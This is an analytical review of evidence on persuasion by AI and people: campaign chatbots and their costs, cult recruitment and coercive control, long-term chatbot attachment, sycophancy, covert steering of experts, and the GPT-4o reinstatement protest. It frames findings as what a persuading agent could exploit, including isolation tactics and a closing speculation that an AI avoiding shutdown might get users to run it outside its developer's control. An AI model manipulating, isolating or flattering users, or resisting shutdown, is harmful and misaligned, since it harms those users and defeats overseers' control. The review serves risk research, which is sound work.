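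Campaigns also do better when they can give voters surprising news that matters to them. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group identified voters who agreed with it and told them that the sitting senator did not. Kalla and Broockman treat such cases as exceptions, because the candidate must hold an unpopular position and the campaign must work hard to find the voters who would care.

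Media that people choose to watch repeatedly may influence them more than any campaign. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns whose cable companies added Fox News between 1996 and 2000 with towns whose companies did not. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that got the channel. The effect on people who watched it must have been larger, because many people in those towns never did.

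Estimates of the persuasion rate depend on how many people are assumed to have received the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), which studies the effect of politicians' rhetoric on donations, estimates that blaming opponents persuaded 0.94% of people who would not otherwise have given to donate, assuming the message could have reached everyone in a county. If it could have reached only a tenth of the county's people, the same data imply a rate of about 9.45%.

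### Exposure against persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that research on digital content has focused on how persuasive a message is, when the number of people it reaches matters more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If a typical video persuades 1% of its viewers, it persuades 100 people in an audience of 10,000. Tripling its persuasiveness would raise that to 300, while showing the original video to a million people would raise it to 10,000.

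The uniform results that Coppock and his colleagues found support this argument as it applies to advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also accepts the argument, and points out that an AI must get past digital platforms' login and verification systems to reach people. Those systems will probably get stricter as AI becomes more powerful.

But the essay compares messages that people have already made, so its conclusion might not apply to a persuader much better than any human. Skilled persuaders can also attract a larger audience. And an agent that needs to persuade one particular person gains little from reaching more people.

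### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertising through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, lowered it to $2.39. Nearly all the money went on getting people to start talking, so a free model would hardly have lowered these costs.

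In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. If conversations have the same effect outside a survey, winning one lasting supporter takes 20 of them and costs $48 to $74. Simon cites $48 to $75, from the published version of the paper. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" is someone who newly supports a policy, not someone who votes differently.

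The comparison depends on a very pessimistic assumption about advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people aren't told to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, because field experiments usually find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They assumed that the chatbot kept all of its effect, and they acknowledge that this could overstate how well it works. The table shows how their figures change under other assumptions.

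| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded person | Chatbot, per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as in the paper) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% for advertisements, 14% for chatbots | $100 | $340–530 |

Chatbots are cheaper only in the first row. The advertisement figures assume a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals gave for the 2024 election. Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10, which would make advertisements cheaper still. But a chatbot probably keeps more of its survey effect than an advertisement, since anyone who replies to it is paying at least some attention. We don't know which method is cheaper, and either could be cheaper by a factor of ten or more.

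Chatbots are also hard to scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and win about 57,000 people. The same researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000. They conclude that ordinary advertising is much easier to scale, but their figures don't show this very clearly. Both totals are small in a country where more than 150 million people vote for president.

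### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

*Don't panic yet*, an essay on the elections of 2023 and 2024, argues that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence on national results. The 2026 US midterms were a better test of AI conversation because campaigns had begun using it to canvass voters by text. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, ran one of these campaigns, though he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

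In AI political texting, a human usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter answers, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, a company that sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by July. Another firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. A partner at the firm said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures come from a company that sells the service, and people in the older political texting business told KERA News that texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

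Tadepalli reports an even lower reply rate of 1.7% in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* AI does well in experiments, and the simplest explanation for its apparent absence elsewhere is that hardly anyone talks to a campaign's chatbot. Another possible explanation is that some campaigns use these systems mainly to find out what voters care about, and CBS News reports that only some try to change minds. A campaign's text also looks like all the other political texts that people ignore, so the low reply rate may be due more to texting than to AI.

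Reply rates don't measure persuasion. Measuring it would require a randomised trial that counted everyone the campaign texted, including those who ignored the texts.

### From a million texts to lasting change

The available figures allow a rough estimate of where a persuader loses most of its audience. If a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, as in Tadepalli's example, 17,000 people remain. If 15% of them exchange ten or more messages, the middle of Vector Political's range, 2,550 have something like a real conversation. If the chatbot is as persuasive as the one Chen and colleagues tested, about 332 of them change their minds at once, and about 128, or roughly one for every 8,000 texts sent, still hold the new view five weeks later.

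The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | People with a lasting change |
|---|---|
| No change | 128 |
| Every change of mind lasts | 332 |
| Everyone who replies has a full conversation | 850 |
| Every conversation changes the person's mind, with the usual fading | 981 |
| Every conversation changes the person's mind for good | 2,550 |
| Everyone replies | 7,500 |
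| Everyone replies and has a full conversation | 50,000 |

A chatbot that persuaded everyone who talked to it, but that people were free to ignore, would win over 2,550 people, about 20 times as many as the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot would win over 50,000 if it had everyone's attention. Exposure makes the larger difference because it starts so low that it could grow almost 400-fold.

The result is sensitive to the reply rate. At the top of both of Vector Political's ranges, with 10% of voters replying and 20% of those having a full conversation, about 1,000 people would have a lasting change of mind. The calculation also favors a higher estimate because it assumes that people who answer a stranger's text are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants.

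If each text costs 4 cents, the campaign pays $40,000, or about $310 for each lasting change. Running the model for all 2,550 full conversations would cost about $130, so cheaper AI would help this campaign far less than an opening message that more people answered. A more capable AI might be able to write one, but a surge of clever texts from strangers could also make people less willing to answer any.

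These numbers would be very different for an AI that people already consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A system with a million regular users wouldn't need to text anyone. If it could steer one conversation with each of them as effectively as in the experiment, it would start from the last row of the table. In practice, few conversations would lead naturally to politics, and users might notice an assistant that kept bringing it up.

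Campaigns have begun trying to influence what these assistants tell voters. The group Run for Something built a tool that tracks what chatbots say about its candidates, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). The tool showed that chatbots often didn't recognise the race for a Denver-area transit board, so one candidate tried to influence their answers by creating profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. Influencing an answer that voters ask for themselves costs far less than getting them to open a text message. Whoever controls the assistant has the same advantage on every subject its users ask about.

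## Cults, coercive control and recruitment through relationships

Cult leaders and abusive partners have got people to give up careers, savings, families and occasionally their lives. No AI experiment has involved comparable requests, so these cases are the best evidence of how much influence one party can gain over another. But they are harder to interpret than experiments, because nobody assigns people to cults at random and because leaders and abusers usually control much more than what their followers and victims hear.

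### Friendship before belief

In the early 1960s the sociologists Lofland and Stark observed a small religious group on America's West Coast that was trying to convert the country. Its members believed that a Korean messiah would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. They changed all the names in *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), but the group was the Unification Church, whose members the public later called Moonies. By mid-1963 it had 21 American converts.

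Lofland and Stark thought seven conditions had to coincide before someone gave their life to the group. The person had to feel frustrated for a long time, be used to seeing problems in religious terms, and be searching for a new faith after finding ordinary churches inadequate. They had to meet the group at a turning point, such as failing at college or moving to a new town. They then had to make friends with a member, have no close ties outside the group that would hold them back, and spend time with members every day.

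Friendship often came before belief. The missionary who brought the movement to America recalled that at first she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She moved into the messiah's house because she enjoyed his company, and only later decided that his message was true. Her first five American converts were three housewives who lived near each other, one of their husbands, and his workmate. Lofland and Stark describe the last stage of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

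An outside relationship could also prevent a conversion. One newly married student was close to joining, but his wife was plainly uncomfortable at the group's meetings. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He stopped believing it completely only months later.

People could agree with the doctrine without doing much about it. The five neighbours accepted the missionary's message many months before they gave the group their time and money, which they did only after she moved into one of their homes, a short walk from the others. Lofland and Stark call a fully committed convert a "deployable agent", which is what a persuader seeking leverage would want. Daily contact may have produced the commitment, but people who let a missionary move in are probably already becoming more committed.

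Lofland and Stark had complete information on only 15 converts and built their theory from the same people it was meant to explain. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), Snow and Phillips found little support for the theory as a whole among American converts to a Buddhist movement. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (1984), Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies and singled out two of the seven conditions, friendship and intensive contact with members.

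Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge reported in 1980 that when Mormon missionaries in Washington State knocked on strangers' doors, about one attempt in a thousand led to a conversion. When the missionaries met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, about half of the attempts did. The comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because someone who agrees to such a meeting is usually interested already. But the missionaries and their message were much the same in both cases, so eloquence can't explain the 500-fold difference.

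In *Networks and Religion*, Everton reviews later research and finds the same pattern in most groups. Among members of the global jihadist movement, for example, 83% joined through a social tie. Lewis (2014) objects in *Social Networks and Conversion* that personal networks are not always the main way converts first encounter a new religion, and that a movement's methods change as it ages. High percentages can also mislead, because we don't know how many friends of members never joined.

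A study of the American civil rights movement had a better comparison group. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project recruited volunteers to register Black voters in Mississippi, where white supremacists murdered three of the project's workers that June. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew. Those who went had more and closer ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations, and had done more civil rights work before. In his 1988 book, McAdam concluded that those who went had not been appreciably more committed to the project than those who withdrew. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) also found that personal ties mattered in a campaign that sent Americans to Nicaragua in the 1980s.

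The link between friendship and activism doesn't seem to arise only because activists befriend each other. Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, found that students were much more likely to protest during college if many of their fellow students had arrived expecting to protest. The effect was strong even among students who had expected not to. Beliefs also mattered in a separate study of civil rights protest, where Biggs found that protesters had stronger grievances and were more hopeful, partly because they wrongly believed that most whites did not support strict segregation. A persuader could try to supply that kind of hope, but someone who joins a protest with friends may need less of it.

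### How many guests became Moonies

The best figures on cult recruitment come from Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how she got access to the Unification Church in Britain in the 1970s. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of members, from which she could pick interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted at least eight hours. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. She published the main results in her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*.

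In 1979 she followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a 1984 review of her book in The Spectator, about 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

This success rate was low for the amount of work involved. The Spectator reports that members never left guests alone and constantly complimented them (someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose). The guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group, so the success rate among everyone whom members approached in the street must have been far lower. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the station was flooded with complaints from indignant listeners who had assumed there were many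 thousands.

But the few who stayed gave the church almost everything. Barker describes a Cambridge graduate who gave up excellent career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street, and was prepared to marry a stranger who might not speak his language. Critics of her conclusions say that keeping 4% of the guests is remarkable. They point out that only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's mass rallies came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. The audiences were too different for a fair comparison, but the critics are right that persuasion with a low success rate can still have a very large effect on a few people.

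An American study suggests who those few people were. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested people during a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71% left. Those who stayed liked the group more and agreed more with its creed than those who left. The 9% who eventually joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than the people who dropped out later. Barker gives the number of participants as 104, so only about nine people joined, and the difference in ties could easily be chance, though it fits the story of the student who left for his wife.

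### The dispute over brainwashing

The idea of brainwashing comes from communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed Westerners and Chinese intellectuals who had been through the government's programmes of "thought reform". Interrogators had kept some of the Westerners in chains and short of sleep until they confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. In 1961 Lifton described eight features of these programmes, including control over everything a person hears and says, constant confession, and a doctrine that nobody may question.

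Relationships seem to have mattered even in prison. Lofland and Stark cite the psychologist Edgar Schein, who found that the most powerful influence on a prisoner was identifying with a cellmate who was further along in reform. But lasting conversions were rare. Captors controlled the food, company and information of the several thousand American prisoners who survived the Korean War, many of them for more than two years, yet only 21 refused to go home.

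The psychologist Margaret Singer, who counselled many former cult members, argued that cults could achieve thought reform without imprisoning people. On her account, a group hides its real aims and changes recruits gradually so that they don't notice. It also fills their time and separates them from anyone who might disagree, until they depend on it for approval. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association refused to endorse a report by a task force she led, because the report lacked scientific rigour. The board added that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the question.

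Barker (1986, *Religious Movements*) reports that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to support the brainwashing theory and sociologists tended to reject it. Its supporters relied mainly on the accounts of former members, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which parents paid someone to kidnap their adult child and hold them until they renounced the group. Deprogrammed people described their former groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to see themselves as victims, or parents may have been more likely to hire kidnappers in the worst cases. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

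Voluntary exit is the strongest evidence against the theory. If most joiners leave within two years without any help, the group's methods are neither irresistible nor irreversible, as Barker concludes. But the workshops may still have caused some people to join, just as a treatment that changes only one patient in 25 can be the reason that patient changed. Testing this would have required inviting some interested people at random and turning others away, which nobody did. The London figures may also understate what the church could achieve, because its recruiters in northern California were reportedly more systematic and more successful.

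Deprogramming was a kind of test of how far controlling someone's surroundings can change their beliefs. Deprogrammers had a locked room, unlimited time and the support of the person's family. Yet Barker reports that their captives frequently returned to the movement, more fanatical than before and less trusting of their parents.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Theodore Long and Jeffrey Hadden, two scholars mentioned in Barker's review, asked whether the theory that people drift into cults through friendship differs much from the theory of brainwashing. Both theories give a large role to new friends and separation from critics. They disagree mainly about whether converts choose freely. That question matters a great deal to a court, but much less to a persuader who only cares how often the method works.

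The most extreme case is Jonestown, Guyana, where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in November 1978, most of them from cyanide. According to Barker, the community had rehearsed the suicide ritual several times. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and some of the adults may not have been willing. Jones's followers were deep in the jungle, his staff held their passports, and armed guards stood nearby, so we can't attribute all the deaths to persuasion. But Jones had earlier persuaded hundreds of people to give him their property and move to another continent. This is hard to reconcile with Mercier's claim that people are most careful about beliefs that could harm them, unless Jones's followers couldn't see the danger when they made each of these sacrifices.

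Jonestown was also very unusual. Barker says that a thousand or more new religious groups may have appeared since the Second World War, and that the People's Temple differed from the others in important ways.

### Coercive control in relationships

An abusive partner needs no doctrine or group of followers to dominate someone. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark argued that police and courts misunderstood domestic abuse because they looked at one assault at a time. In many of the cases he worked on, the assaults were fairly minor, but they were part of a pattern that took away the victim's freedom. England and Wales made this pattern a crime in 2015.

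Stark writes mainly about men who control women. The abuser usually isolates his partner first, by picking fights with her friends or objecting whenever she visits her family. He monitors her phone, her spending and where she goes. He takes over the money and the car, so she needs his permission for ordinary things. He also sets rules about what she wears or how she cleans the house, and she knows he may hurt her or take the children if she breaks a rule.

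Most coercive control isn't persuasion. Threats are coercion, and a man can empty his wife's bank account without changing her mind about anything. Persuasion matters most early on, when he charms her, talks her into giving up her job or moving away from her family, and convinces her that her friends dislike her. It matters again when she thinks of leaving and he promises to change. In between, she may obey him without believing anything he says.

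One way to distinguish persuasion from coercion is to ask what would remain if the control ended. Someone who obeyed out of fear can stop once she is safe, but if her abuser told her for years that she couldn't cope alone, she may still believe it. Whether she stays is a poor test of persuasion, because the danger is often greatest when a victim leaves.

Stark's evidence comes largely from court cases and from women who sought help, so we can't use it to estimate how often attempts at control succeed. It mostly misses people who end a relationship the first time a partner demands to read their messages. Barker could show that most people resisted the Moonies because she also followed those who walked away. There is no equivalent figure for people who resist abusive partners.

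### What deep influence needs

These cases have some conditions in common, and a persuader can create each of them partly with words and partly by controlling someone's surroundings.

| Condition | What skill with words can do | What control of surroundings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Make someone want to come back | Keep them there, by living with them or holding workshops far from home |
| Isolation | Convince them that outsiders are hostile or wicked | Cut off their phone, transport or money |
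| A group | Attract the first few members | Surround them with members every day |
| A need met | Notice what they lack and offer it | Make them depend on the persuader for a home or an income |

Meeting a need probably depends most on the persuader's skill, but also on luck and timing. Lofland and Stark's converts were looking for a new religion when they met the group, and many other groups could have satisfied them. Lofland and Stark thought the group's advantage over its rivals was simply that its members were there at the right time. A skilful persuader may therefore gain more from recognising people at a turning point than from knowing what to say to everyone else.

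Members of a group provide company, watch each other, and make an odd belief seem normal, which one eloquent leader can't do alone. Barker noticed that Moonies could discuss their doubts with almost nobody, since they saw outsiders as satanic and a fellow member might feel obliged to report them. Everton describes a doomsday group that Stark and Bainbridge studied, in which 14% of the leaders' direct relatives left early, compared with two thirds of members who had no relatives in the group. The relatives may have been firmer believers to begin with, but they also had much more to lose by leaving. Abusive partners show that a group isn't essential when the persuader directly controls enough of the victim's life.

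Isolating members helps a movement keep them, but it can make it harder to recruit new ones. According to *Affective Commitment* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Hare Krishna devotees had to give up the company of anyone outside the movement. Everton reports that a study by David Snow and colleagues found that most movements recruit through their members' friends, with the Hare Krishnas as the one exception. The devotees had no outside friends left to recruit. A movement that wants to grow quickly therefore has to leave its members in contact with people who might persuade them to leave.

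Control over a person's surroundings often starts with persuasion. Jones's followers agreed to go to Guyana, and victims of abusive partners usually chose to move in with them. An agent that could only talk could offer time and attention, as companion chatbots already do, and might persuade someone to drop their friends, but it couldn't lock a door or hide a passport. It would come closer to that kind of control if people let it screen their messages and manage their money.

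## Long-term use of AI companions and assistants

Barnes thought that an AI people talked to every day for months might influence them as much as a partner does. The best direct test so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), found very little influence of this kind. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

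Eight weeks of hidden argument from a chatbot moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

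### Resistance or low exposure

The small effect could mean that people resist an AI that slips politics into ordinary answers, or that they rarely brought up the relevant subject. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. Assuming the effect didn't fade, the result is what we would expect if about 9% of people raised the subject once and hidden argument worked as well as open argument. If a quarter of people raised it once, hidden argument would have been about 38% as effective as open argument, and if everyone did, about 9% as effective.

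It is unlikely that people both discussed the policy often and felt the full effect each time. If everyone had discussed it once a week, with each discussion adding 0.36 SDs and 40% of the accumulated shift surviving each month, attitudes would have moved by about 1.5 SDs after eight weeks, or 45 times as far as they did.

Hidden arguments are probably weaker too, because AI seems to win open debates by making dozens of factual claims, and it can't fit that many into an answer about something else without revealing that it is trying to persuade. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

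Attitudes might barely change because people resist persuasion or because they hear few arguments. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying how often a chatbot raises a subject. If attitudes still barely changed after twenty short arguments, that would be strong evidence of resistance. If low exposure were the explanation, people would be protected only on subjects they seldom discuss with an AI. Someone who consults an assistant about their job every day gives it many chances to influence what they do at work.

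### Attachment and dependence

Most long trials of chatbots have measured loneliness and dependence instead of persuasion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that participants earned $100 for finishing.

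Loneliness fell very slightly over the four-week trial, but people also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

Studies with a better comparison group also have conflicting results on loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that on four days out of seven, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than a control group did. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, report the opposite for general-purpose assistants. They had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or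 one day. The two-week group was slightly less lonely afterwards, and remained so two weeks after going back to AI.

That second result is fragile. According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, the effect was smaller than the researchers had designed the study to detect, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. But participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to AI, which is a plausible explanation. Isolation helps cults keep their members, and an assistant could mildly isolate its users just by being convenient.

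The most informative trial tested whether people become more attached to an AI that behaves like a friend than to one that behaves like a tool. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for friendship. They recruited 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their personal lives and feelings, and half debated British policy. The table shows how much higher, on a 100-point scale, people with a warm version rated various statements than people with a cold one.

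| What people reported | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | 10.3 |
| Relying on the AI or acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Being comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The warm versions became less appealing with time. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week still grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to like their AI less while becoming sadder to stop using it. This happened to one more person in every 11 among those who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics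 with a cold one. A month with a warm version did not measurably improve mental health or social life.

Reporting sadness takes little effort, so Kirk and colleagues also told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

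Moderately warm versions of the AI produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. An agent could therefore gain only so much by acting friendlier, but a skilful one would stop at the most effective level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level.

Four weeks is also short for a relationship, and the participants hadn't been looking for one. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews earlier research on people who chose to use companion apps. These users trusted the AI more and told it more over time, and some formed attachments when they were distressed or isolated. The studies had no randomly chosen comparison group, but cult converts also often met the group at a difficult time in their lives.

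### From attachment to belief

Attachment gives an AI more of someone's time and trust, but it doesn't necessarily make the person believe what the AI is trying to persuade them of. Kirk and colleagues found one change in belief. After a month, people who had used a warm version rated AI systems 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Among people who had talked to a warm version only once, the difference in the second rating was 0.9 points a month later, which could easily be chance.

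This might mean that the effects of repeated conversations add up. But the people who had only one conversation answered a month later, so its effect may just have faded. The warm versions also expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and most people have little other evidence on that subject. The same methods would probably be less effective at changing someone's view of immigration.

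In a more direct test in the same trial, participants talked with the AI every week about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues leave those results for a separate paper. If people gave more to charity as they became more attached, that would be the first good evidence that an AI's influence grows with the relationship.

A model's memory of earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference to its appeal. Half the participants had a model that received summaries of what they had told it before. They noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for the other half, but they didn't find it more engaging or likeable. Even without memory, warm versions seemed to remember people better than cold ones did. The small effect of memory fits the finding that personal data adds little to a persuasive message, although a month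 of ten-minute chats may not reveal much about someone.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Warmer chatbots are often more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard questions, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these settings covered a slightly wider range than participants encountered. Developers can also make a chatbot sycophantic by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it was too flattering, saying it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions.

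An AI that always agrees with people can make them surer of what they already think, though it can't move them towards a goal of its own. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

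The same thing doesn't seem to happen with politics. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which chatbots tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The chatbots failed to strengthen those views but lowered people's confidence in them for up to 21 days. People have probably already heard most of the arguments for their own politics, whereas a chatbot may be the only outsider they tell about a quarrel with a flatmate, and it gets only their side.

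An agent could earn a person's trust by agreeing with them and then ask for something unwelcome. Mercier would expect this to fail, since he thinks demagogues lose influence when they stray too far from what their audience wants. Researchers could test this prediction by having people use either a flattering or a frank assistant for several weeks, and then having both assistants make the same unwelcome request.

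In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

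Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner across 50 to 100 or more exchanges and seemed to send its words almost unchanged. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, so training a model on that feedback could make the problem worse.

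These risks became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. They also examined each conversation separately and mostly measured potential rather than actual effects on users. Their figures therefore can't show whether a person comes to rely on an assistant more over several months, for example by first asking for help with one message and later asking for permission to go out.

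### Being the first place people look

An assistant can influence people who rely on it for answers, even if they feel no affection for it. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading models that had no instructions to persuade. The study covered 4,088 people and 65 proposals, and the conversations lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of those who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions moved in similar directions to those in deliberative polls, where randomly chosen citizens study balanced material and question experts. The shifts were smaller than in experiments that tell a model to persuade.

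*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that models told to argue for a side shifted people's views, but that ordinary informative conversations had no clear effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But this study measured whether people moved towards the model's own political leaning, while Hewitt and colleagues measured movement in any direction. Both results can be true if today's assistants inform people without drawing them towards the assistants' own politics. An agent with a goal would behave more like the models told to argue.

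People are easier to lead when they have no settled view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and then recommend continuing or ending a policy. At each of four steps, the expert had to choose between two defensible methods. Unknown to the experts, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

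Participants chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's leaning had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

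The experts had little reason to resist, because both methods were reasonable and nothing outside the experiment depended on the choice. The study doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad method. But many real decisions are between defensible options, such as which supplier to use or which research to fund. An agent that settled most of these could have a lot of power in an organisation without asking anyone to do something they would recognise as a mistake.

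Advice can also change what people do without changing their understanding. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budget, and the AI usually told them to spend less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics and their explanations for inflation largely unchanged.

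These results can be reconciled with Kalla's, because his chatbot raised unrequested objections to views people already held, while the experts and households wanted help with a decision they hadn't made yet. An assistant that gives useful answers for months might therefore greatly influence its users' practical choices but barely influence their politics. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether that influence grows, because the experts and households each used the AI for a single task or conversation.

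### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested online. Some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

The protest is an example of attachment leading to action, and it changed a large company's decision within about a day. But writing a post took protesters only a few minutes, and restoring an old model required little of OpenAI. Some protesters just preferred GPT-4o for their work, and nobody knows how many were emotionally attached to it.

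There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign. Its users acted for their own reasons, so we can't tell how much more they would have done if it had asked them for help. An agent that wanted to avoid being switched off might not need to change anyone's mind, since its users would already want to keep it. It would need persuasion to get them to do something more demanding than complaining, such as helping it run on a computer its developer didn't control.

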